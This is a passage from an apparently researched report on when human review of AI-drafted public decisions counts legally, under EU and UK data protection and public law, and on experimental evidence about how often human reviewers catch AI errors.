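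Mrs Lind can ask for a copy of her personal data and appeal to a tribunal whichever side of the threshold the decision falls on. But Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that an organisation can read the rule narrowly, so that any human involvement takes a decision outside it, and tell people nothing about the automation. Someone who doesn't know that software prepared a decision has no reason to ask whether the human check was real. Levitina argues that organisations should disclose automation in every case and explain how much of the work a person did.

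### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal effect on a person, or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a disability allowance, for example, has a legal effect. The Article allows such decisions if the organisation needs them for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health.

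Most disputes are about the word "solely" in Article 22. In their 2017 guidelines, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading, which would have made one click by a caseworker enough to avoid the article. Levitina explains that the guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers more than one source of information. If an employee simply applies automated profiles to people and has no real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

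The guidelines give much less detail on the quality of the reviewer. Levitina mainly criticises the GDPR for requiring meaningful intervention without setting quality requirements for the people who intervene. The AI Act adds duties on competence and training, but only for high-risk systems. If a tired or prejudiced caseworker reads the whole file and makes up her own mind, the decision counts as human, and Mrs Lind loses the Article 22 safeguards even if the chatbot would have treated her better.

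### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data to calculate how likely people are to repay their debts, and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down a loan application, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

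If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed the applicant an explanation under Article 22. The lender had made the decision, possibly with a member of staff involved, but didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score. SCHUFA knew, but said it hadn't decided anything.

The EU Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The Court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. It also settled an old argument about Article 22, which is worded as a right, by treating it as a prohibition in principle. An organisation can therefore break it even if the person never objects.

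The judgment doesn't define "strongly" as a percentage, and one would be hard to interpret. If caseworkers follow a chatbot's recommendation in 98 claims out of 100, they may be deferring to it, or they may have read the files and agreed. Whether they opened the files, and for how long, is better evidence than the rate of agreement.

For public bodies, the closest parallel to SCHUFA is probably a contractor that assesses claimants with AI and sends recommendations to a benefits agency. If the agency almost always follows them, a court could well find that the contractor's output is the decision. When the agency runs the chatbot itself, it can't blame another organisation for missing information, and the simpler question is whether its own staff did more than pass the output along.

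The SCHUFA judgment is harder to apply to summaries than to scores. A summary can settle the outcome by what it omits, even if it recommends nothing, as in Mrs Lind's case. The judgment leaves open whether a text without a recommendation can be a decision. A court would be unlikely to call such a text a decision if the official had access to the file and real freedom to decide.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

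In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would have replaced Article 22's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may make them, while keeping the same three grounds. The Commission also wanted to clarify that a company may automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a human could have made it.

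EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment and credit, and human intervention a formality. The objection is strongest for contracts, where the Commission's clarification would remove an argument that people can now use against a lender or employer. It is weaker for public bodies, which usually rely on a statute. The Commission's wording still permitted these decisions "only where" one of the grounds applied, so a benefits office would still have needed legal authority.

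The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have moved back towards the current text. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), circulated in May, restores the right "not to be subject" to a solely automated decision. Its explanatory part keeps the Commission's point about contracts and adds that a company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

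The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The May draft predates that position, so its wording may have changed. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament also has a position, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In June, two parliamentary committees published a joint draft that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expected Parliament's position in February 2027. That date now looks optimistic because a split in the largest political group has paused the talks, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish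 employers' confederation.

For now the existing Article 22 applies. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the May draft defines "solely", so under either, the guidelines and the SCHUFA judgment would still determine when a human check counts.

### The UK test since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, describes a move away from prohibition. Organisations may now make most solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards. They must inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

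The old approach still applies to sensitive data. An organisation may not base a significant decision on such data by automated means alone unless the person explicitly consents, or there is a substantial public interest and a law or contract supports the decision. Mrs Lind's claim depends on letters from her doctors, and an asylum claim often depends on a person's religion or political opinions. In both kinds of case, if the office's human check turns out to be a formality, the office may have had no power to decide in this way.

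Unlike the EU text, Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one in which "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. A chatbot that concludes that Mrs Lind is well enough to work is probably profiling her. It is less clear whether a chatbot that only summarises her file is doing so.

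The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) has parallel rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies. It uses the same definition but covers only decisions with adverse effects. The police can also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A token check at that point would deprive the person of their only remaining protection.

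Parliament left the word "meaningful" to others. Ministers can make regulations that class particular arrangements as meaningful involvement or not, subject to a vote in both Houses. Meanwhile, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March 2026, proposes criteria for the person involved. That person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
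- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the individual affected. Designing the system doesn't count, because the designer works long before anyone makes a claim. Typing in the data doesn't count either. The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee as repeatedly late. If an HR manager reviews the attendance data and then decides to issue a warning, a person has made the decision. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

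The ICO also expects the reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision and considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient. If a benefits office issues 1,000 refusals and a supervisor properly examines 50 of them before they go out, the other 950 are still solely automated. The office can use sampling for quality control, but it can't use those 50 reviews to deny the other 950 people their safeguards.

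These criteria are not final law. The consultation on the draft ran until 29 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, and the ICO planned to publish final guidance and a revised impact assessment afterwards. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind UK courts, although they may take it into account.

There is evidence that organisations misjudge whether the law would count their decisions as made by a person. The ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy reports that many described their tools as decision support, but that the ICO's evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved. In a government survey cited by the ICO, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% said they checked them significantly. These figures are self-reported, and the employers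 in the recruitment study would presumably have described their own practice in similar terms.

### Powers that officials may not give away

Public authorities must also follow rules that judges developed long before data protection law. If a statute gives a power to a particular person or body, nobody else may exercise it unless the statute allows this. English courts make an exception for government ministers. In *Carltona* (1943), a case about the wartime requisition of a factory, the Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants could decide in a minister's name, because no minister could deal with every case personally and the minister still answered to Parliament for what the officials did.

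Treating a chatbot as one of those officials would be a considerable step. Parliament has sometimes expressly authorised software to make decisions. Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, a computer may make many of the benefit decisions that fall to the Secretary of State, as long as an officer is responsible for operating it. Where a statute has no such provision, an authority has to show that a person with the power to decide actually exercised that power.

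An official may lawfully take advice or have someone else prepare a draft, but it can be hard to tell when the advice has become the decision. In *Lavender* (1970), a company sought permission to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide, but followed a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A manager who tells caseworkers to refuse every claim that a chatbot marks "refuse" creates much the same arrangement.

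The reasoning resembles that in SCHUFA, as both courts looked beyond who formally made the decision, but the consequences differ. An automated decision under Article 22 can be lawful if the organisation has a legal ground for it and provides the required safeguards, but a decision by someone without the power to make it is unlawful however accurate it is, and the court will normally send it back for the right person to decide.

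### The duty to find out

An official can keep her decision-making power and still use it badly by not finding out enough. In the leading English case, *Tameside* (1976), the education secretary had ordered a council near Manchester to carry out a school reorganisation that its newly elected councillors had dropped. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

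*AI in local decision making*, by the British law firm Browne Jacobson, applies this duty to councils that use AI. A council that can't explain where an important input came from, or how relevant and reliable it is, may struggle to defend a decision that relied on it. For a chatbot summary, reasonable steps could include testing the tool on old cases, giving staff the source documents and telling them what kinds of material the tool tends to omit.

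*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* places the duty of inquiry within the law on rationality. The official chooses how far to inquire, and a judge intervenes only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiries sufficient. Courts may demand more when liberty is at stake. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, discusses a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a stricter duty in some decisions to detain migrants.

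An Australian case comes closer to Mrs Lind's problem. In *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a minister was deciding whether to grant land to Aboriginal owners. A mining company had sent earlier ministers information about how the grant would affect its uranium deposit, but the department's briefing for the new minister left this out. The High Court of Australia found the decision invalid. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that ministers can't read every document and may rely on a summary. But if the summary omits an important fact that the minister is legally bound to consider, the minister has failed to consider it. The English Court of Appeal used similar reasoning in a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava.

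Nobody in *Peko-Wallsend* had to show that the minister was lazy or that the civil servants acted in bad faith. Mrs Lind's second medical letter is the kind of fact that the scheme's rules require an official to consider. If a court followed *Peko-Wallsend*, it would not matter whether a chatbot or a junior civil servant had left the letter out.

### Four caseworkers

Suppose Mrs Lind's office employs four caseworkers, who all receive refusals drafted by the same chatbot. Anna approves 200 drafts a day. Ben has plenty of time but reads only the chatbot's summary. Carla reads the file and reaches a provisional view before reading the draft. David reads the file too, but his manager has forbidden him to override the chatbot. The table applies the ICO's draft criteria to them.

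| | Anna | Ben | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews while the outcome can change | In form | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can influence the outcome | In form | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has authority to change it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Understands the system | Depends on training | Depends on training | Depends on training | Depends on training |
| Takes the relevant data into account | No | Only what is in the summary | Yes | Yes, but without effect |

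Anna has two and a quarter minutes per draft in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. That is too little time to read a 60-page medical file, though it might be enough if each letter depended on one simple fact, such as the claimant's date of birth. Perhaps she opens five files a day because something in the draft looks odd, and reads those properly. She has then made five decisions, and the other 195 are very likely solely automated under both EU and UK law. Because the claims involve health data, the office needs a specific legal basis for those 195 as well as the safeguards.

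Ben is the hardest to classify. He has time and authority, and he thinks about what he reads. He has considered all "the relevant data" if the phrase means the material on his screen, but not if it means the evidence in the claim, because he has seen only what the chatbot selected. The second reading fits the purpose of the test better, because otherwise an office could make any check count as meaningful by showing its staff less. The European guidelines, which call for several sources of information, also support this reading. Still, a court might accept that Ben made the decision, particularly if the summary contained no recommendation and he could open the file whenever he had doubts.

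The refusal could still be unlawful because, under the approach in *Peko-Wallsend*, Ben has failed to consider the second doctor's letter. Mrs Lind would have lost her safeguards against automated decisions because a person made the decision. She would have to show under public law that Ben decided without the main piece of evidence, and she could do that only if she discovered what was missing from the summary.

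Carla makes her own decisions under any of these tests, even if she agrees with the chatbot every time, since neither data protection law nor public law requires disagreement. She should note her provisional view before opening the draft, because the office may later have to prove what she did, and a log showing 100% agreement would look the same for someone who never reads anything. Her method saves the office the least time, little more than it takes to write the letter.

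David has found the second letter and thinks Mrs Lind should get the allowance, but he has to send the refusal. The decision is therefore solely automated for data protection purposes, however carefully he read her claim. If the statute gives the power to caseworkers, the manager's instruction is also open to the same objection as the policy in *Lavender*. If David could refer disputed claims to a manager who examined the evidence afresh and was free to grant them, that manager would be the human decision maker for the claims he referred. For claims he did not refer, the office would need to show that he had a genuine choice about whether to refer them.

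## How often human reviewers catch errors

A caseworker can meet every legal criterion for meaningful involvement and still miss the second doctor's letter. Many experiments have measured how people respond to a machine's mistakes, but most used older tools that produce a score, a category or a yes-or-no recommendation. Far fewer have used text written by general-purpose AI.

### Hiring and lending

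The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, ran one of the largest experiments, recruiting 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

In the experiment, a game played for money, members of the public acted as applicants. They first did timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used their results to train two versions of a conventional prediction tool. The "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" version used neither. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, earning more if a chosen applicant had performed well. A third of the professionals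 had no tool, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic version.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the discriminatory advice. They followed neither closely. When the tool rated one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even so, the advice changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals without a tool favoured women, those with the fair tool showed no preference, and those with the generic tool favoured men. The generic tool also led professionals to discriminate against Italians.

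The researchers had warned everyone in the generic group that relying on the tool could lead them to discriminate, but the warning did not prevent the effect. However, nobody had asked the professionals to look for discrimination, and the payments gave them a reason to ignore it. In the researchers' tests, the generic tool predicted performance correctly about 91% of the time and the fair one about 85%. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Reviewers may therefore treat a discriminatory recommendation as a good one if their employer rewards only accurate predictions.

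People deferred to recommendations far more in a University of Washington experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 528 people, recruited online, four minutes to choose three of five job candidates. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so any sensible shortlist had a majority from one group. The researchers made up the recommendations to imitate a language model with different degrees of racial bias. They based the moderate degree on how three real models had ranked similar CVs, but participants never saw any text from a model.

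Participants chose white and other candidates at about the same rate when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the advice for well-paid jobs favoured only white candidates, 90% of shortlists had a white majority. When it favoured only the other group, 91% had a majority from that group. Under moderate bias towards white candidates, the advice favoured them 74% of the time and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even people who rated the advice as poor followed it in some conditions.

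The two experiments probably had different results partly because their candidates differed. In the Washington experiment, following the advice did not lead to worse choices, because the serious candidates were equally good. Participants also received a flat fee. The JRC's professionals compared people who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and had opinions about which of these mattered.

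The Washington result also shows a limit of checking one case at a time. A shortlist of two white candidates and one Black candidate is defensible when all three are equally qualified. The bias becomes visible only when someone counts the choices across many shortlists, so even a careful reviewer can't detect it by judging each shortlist separately.

### Mammograms and knee scans

Medical experiments can measure more directly how often reviewers catch errors, because a diagnosis is usually right or wrong. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but were supplied by the researchers. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12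 of the other 40.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports how often radiologists chose the correct category for mammograms that came with an AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were correct 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists miscategorised more than half of those mammograms.

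Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals diagnosed torn knee ligaments more accurately with a detection tool. In a crossover experiment based at Peking University Third Hospital, each clinician diagnosed the same 200 scans with and without the tool, two weeks apart. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the tool and 96.4% with it. The tool alone was right in about 91% of cases, so clinicians and tool together did better than either alone.

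The tool still misled clinicians in 132 of the 8,000 assisted diagnoses, where it was wrong and a clinician who had been right without it gave a wrong answer. These cases made up 45.5% of the remaining mistakes. Yet none of the clinicians the researchers interviewed believed the tool had misled them. Caseworkers' own reports that a chatbot doesn't influence them are therefore weak evidence.

The clinicians had some advantages over the radiologists. Their tool showed its confidence in each diagnosis, and the researchers had shown them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely. Their tool was also wrong less often than the radiologists' tool. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these advantages mattered.

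Clinicians in everyday practice have also caught most of a computer's mistakes. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

### The arithmetic of review

A general formula covers cases like the earlier example of 1,000 refusals. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong before review, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *w* her wrongful override rate. She misses a share 1 − *d* of the wrong outputs and spoils a share *w* of the correct ones. The error rate after review is therefore:

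*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*w*

As an illustration, if 5% of a chatbot's drafts are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of these but introduces errors into 3% of the correct drafts, then 2% of all drafts stay wrong and another 2.85% become wrong, for a total of 4.85%. Checking every draft therefore leaves only three fewer errors per 2,000 drafts. If only 2% of the drafts are wrong to begin with, the same reviewer raises the error rate to 3.74%.

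Review reduces errors when the final rate is below *p*. Rearranging the formula gives the condition *pd* > (1 − *p*)*w*, which is the same as:

*p* > *w* / (*w* + *d*)

With a catch rate of 60% and a wrongful override rate of 3%, the break-even point is 3/63, or about 4.8%. This is the same threshold of one output in 21 as for the earlier reviewer, who caught 40% of errors and wrongly overrode 2% of correct refusals. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the catch rate to the wrongful override rate, which is 20 to 1 for both reviewers.

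The left side of the condition, *pd*, is the share of all outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that she makes wrong. Review therefore reduces errors if more than half of her changes are improvements. An office can test this without knowing the chatbot's error rate by checking, for each draft that reviewers changed, which version was right. In the example with 2% wrong drafts, only 29% of the changes would be improvements.

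Applying the formula to the two medical experiments gives the results below. The calculation treats every wrong answer after a correct suggestion as a wrongful override.

| Reviewers | Wrong suggestions | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors after review | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 30% | 20% | 20% | 38% | 51% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 30% | 25% | 19% | 36% | 43% |
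| Radiologists, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% | 29% | 28% |
| Clinicians reading knee scans | 9% | 67% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 1% |

The less experienced radiologists made a bad set of suggestions worse, and the most experienced barely improved it. The clinicians reading knee scans caught errors at about one and a half times the rate of the best radiologists, but the larger difference was that they almost never changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. If both rates stayed the same, these clinicians would have improved the output of any tool that was wrong more than about 1% of the time.

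If an office considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful payment, the break-even point for checking refusals falls from 4.8% to about 1% for the illustrative reviewer, so checking them is worthwhile even when the chatbot is fairly accurate. The same weighting raises the break-even point for checking approvals, because a reviewer who overturns a correct approval causes a wrongful refusal.

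How often reviewers catch errors may also change when the system does. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by researchers in the field, reports that people have more trouble telling right outputs from wrong ones as systems become more advanced. It asks how often a doctor who is right in 80% of cases could tell when to overrule a tool that is right in 90%. An office that buys a better chatbot therefore can't assume its reviewers will catch the same share of the remaining mistakes.

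A reviewer who approves everything does not change the error rate, but her presence may still do harm by leading people to trust the decisions more than they should. In-Mind points to strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved.

### When people and AI do better together

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, can help show whether the radiologists or the clinicians are more typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but they did worse by 0.23 than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

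The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding AI improved performance by 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One research team tested several tasks using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI were right 69% of the time. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%.

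The system alone had an error rate of 27% in both tasks. Human involvement raised it to 31% for the hotel reviews and cut it to 10% for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. A caseworker who knows the benefit rules and has the file open may resemble the people who identified birds. A caseworker who has to guess from a one-page summary whether a claimant's illness will last is probably closer to the people who judged hotel reviews.

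Those experiments mostly used older tools. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the measurements included the AI working alone, so the 0.35 figure is based on far less evidence. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied so widely between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any one office.

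The relevant comparison depends on the office's options. If the law allows only a caseworker to refuse a claim, the office cannot use the chatbot alone, however well it performs. The relevant comparison is then between caseworkers who use the chatbot and those who don't, and both analyses favour using it. Where full automation is lawful, the fact that caseworkers using the chatbot do worse than the better of caseworker or chatbot alone becomes a serious argument against reviewing every case.

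### Text written by language models

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Half of the physicians had access to a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Physicians who had copied the model's answers would have done better, so deference to the model was not the main problem.

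A trial in real clinics found no sign of copying either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of specialists who had help from a chatbot with the notes of those who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is good evidence that the specialists did not adopt the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison does not show how often they caught errors, because similar notes could contain the same mistakes or none.

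The best figures for how often AI-generated text is wrong come from legal research. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries, and another in which general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time. It also reports that newer ChatGPT models did not consistently invent fewer citations than older ones, and that GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

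When error rates are this high, even a mediocre check is valuable. The illustrative reviewer who achieved almost nothing when 5% of drafts were wrong would cut an error rate of 17% to about 9%. Courts and offices that use chatbots for legal research therefore have much more reason to check every answer than those that use a well-tested tool for a routine task.

Lawyers nevertheless let many of these errors through. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year. Anyone who signed such a filing either did not check it or checked it badly. But this count does not give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many fabricated citations lawyers removed before filing or how many the courts have never noticed.

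A real statute applied to the wrong point is harder to catch than an invented case, which a search in a legal database will usually expose. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes about public contracts. The judgments they wrote cited nonexistent provisions and misapplied real ones. They looked correct at first glance even to the exam's jury, which found the errors when it marked the papers. A judge with a heavy caseload may not read a draft that closely.

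Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested how well five AI models found them. The best, GPT-5 working as an agent, caught 84.4% of the errors, a higher share than most of the human reviewers described above. But it scored only 55% on a measure that also counts false alarms, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false. A lawyer who uses it must still look up each flagged citation, or she may delete a sound one. All five models also did poorly on the subtler errors.

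It is still uncertain whether fluent prose makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly. A fair test would give reviewers the same wrong recommendation as a bare "refuse" and as a well-written letter, and compare how many accept each.

### Attempts to improve the catch rate

One natural remedy is for the reviewer to reach her own view before she sees the output, as the caseworker Carla did. The hiring and medical experiments above did not compare this order with the usual one. The knee study comes closest. It identified a range of scores in which the tool misled clinicians more often than it corrected them, and estimated that withholding the tool's diagnoses in that range would have reduced misleading events by 41.7%. The estimate combines answers the clinicians had already given, so it does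 not show how they would behave with a tool that withheld diagnoses.

Carla's method saves so little time that an office could use it only for claims where a mistake would do the most damage. Alternatively, the office could ask for a provisional view on one decisive question, such as whether the medical evidence shows a recent change.

Evidence that explanations help reviewers is weaker than their popularity suggests. The JRC's tools showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but the generic tool still influenced the professionals. In their first meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations or from showing the system's confidence, which RSNA suggests as a safeguard for mammograms. Their 2026 analysis did link explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but the experiments with explanations may have differed from the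 others in further ways. In a direct comparison reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who used a deliberately biased AI model were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A chatbot's explanation is also generated text, so it can repeat the chatbot's earlier mistakes. If the chatbot left out the second doctor's letter, it may attribute the refusal to a lack of medical evidence. A page reference after each statement is more useful because the caseworker can check it in seconds. References help her catch invented or distorted facts, but not omissions. To catch those, she needs a list of every document in the file, with the ones the summary does not cite marked.

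Planted errors are wrong outputs that managers slip into a reviewer's work to see whether she notices. They are a sound way to measure a catch rate, and the mammogram study used them for this. It is less certain that they also keep people alert. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had repeatedly come across fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who never had. Coming across errors may make people more careful, but careful people also find more errors, and the survey cannot show which explains the difference.

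Too many planted errors could make reviewers suspicious of correct outputs and raise the wrongful override rate. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) examined a similar problem in radiology in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*. They used a set of mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to study how readers respond when the disease is common. An office that plants errors should therefore keep them rare in everyday work and count the false alarms. It must also ensure that no planted refusal reaches a claimant.

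A reviewer who has two minutes for a 60-page file clearly needs more time, but more time is not always enough. The 50 physicians in the 2024 trial spent about nine minutes on each case, and those with the language model still scored well below the model alone. The Washington experiment allowed about a minute per qualified candidate because real recruiters are also rushed, but it had no group with more time, so it can't show how much of the deference was due to haste. An office could test the effect of haste by giving some of its reviewers half the usual number of files for a month.

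Training seems to help most when it covers the specific tool. The clinicians in the knee study had seen examples of the tool's mistakes and performed well, although the study had no untrained group for comparison. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they are also trained in AI. The evidence for raising general awareness is weaker. In the Washington experiment, participants who took a test of unconscious bias before choosing candidates selected people who did not fit the stereotype up to 13% more often, but the comparisons between individual groups were not statistically significant.

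Giving reviewers feedback would cost less. The professionals in the JRC study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well, and that nobody had told them when to override the tool. The EU Policy Lab, which helped to run the study, recommends in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that employers give reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. A caseworker has no reason to change her habits if she never learns that most of her overrides were mistakes.

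Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than any of these. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people and AI handled different parts of a task, the results were better than those of people alone and better than those of whichever did best alone. They warn that the comparison does not prove that dividing the work caused the better results. In a benefits office, the chatbot might list every passage in the file that mentions a change in the claimant's health, and the caseworker might decide what the passages prove instead of looking for faults in a finished letter.

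### Measuring review before relying on it

Before an office relies on review, it has to decide what counts as an error. Errors include wrong refusals, correct refusals that give a false reason, and summaries that omit a decisive letter, even if the claim fails on other grounds. The office can then run old claims with known outcomes through the chatbot and count the chatbot's errors by type of claim. A single average could hide poor results on long files if the chatbot does well on short ones.

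Reviewers should check a mix of correct and incorrect outputs under their normal conditions, with the usual screen, targets and number of files, because they will probably catch more errors than usual if they have no other work and a researcher is sitting beside them. The office should record the catch rate separately for invented facts, omissions and misapplied rules, because a reviewer can be good at catching one of these and bad at catching another.

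Measuring the wrongful override rate requires a larger test than measuring the catch rate. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 wrong outputs, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If they wrongly change 3 of 100 correct outputs, the true override rate could be below 1% or above 8%, too wide a range to show whether review helps. With 30 wrongly changed out of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 2% to 4%. At a catch rate of 60%, review would then break even, correcting as many errors as it introduces, at an AI error rate between about 3% and 6%.

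The office should also give the same claims to caseworkers who have no chatbot, and record how long each arrangement takes. Otherwise it may credit the reviewers with results they would have achieved without the chatbot, or fail to notice that checking takes longer than deciding from scratch. It should compare outcomes across groups of claimants too, since the kind of bias in the Washington experiment does not show up in single files.

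If the chatbot's error rate is below the break-even point, the office may do better by checking only a sample. Where the law requires a person to decide each case, the office has to redesign the reviewer's task until her changes do more good than harm. It should repeat the measurements whenever the provider updates the model or managers raise the number of files per day, because either can alter all three rates.

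## Which outputs the law singles out for review

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight when a provider intends a system for a purpose on the Act's list, such as examining asylum claims, whether the system is a scoring tool or a chatbot. Canada and the US federal government instead start from how a decision can affect the person.

### The list of high-risk uses

*Article 6* of the AI Act contains two routes into the high-risk category. One covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The other, which matters for public offices, is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) go through the list use by use. Four areas cover most of the decisions that concern officials, police and judges:

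- **Benefits:** evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public assistance, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming it.
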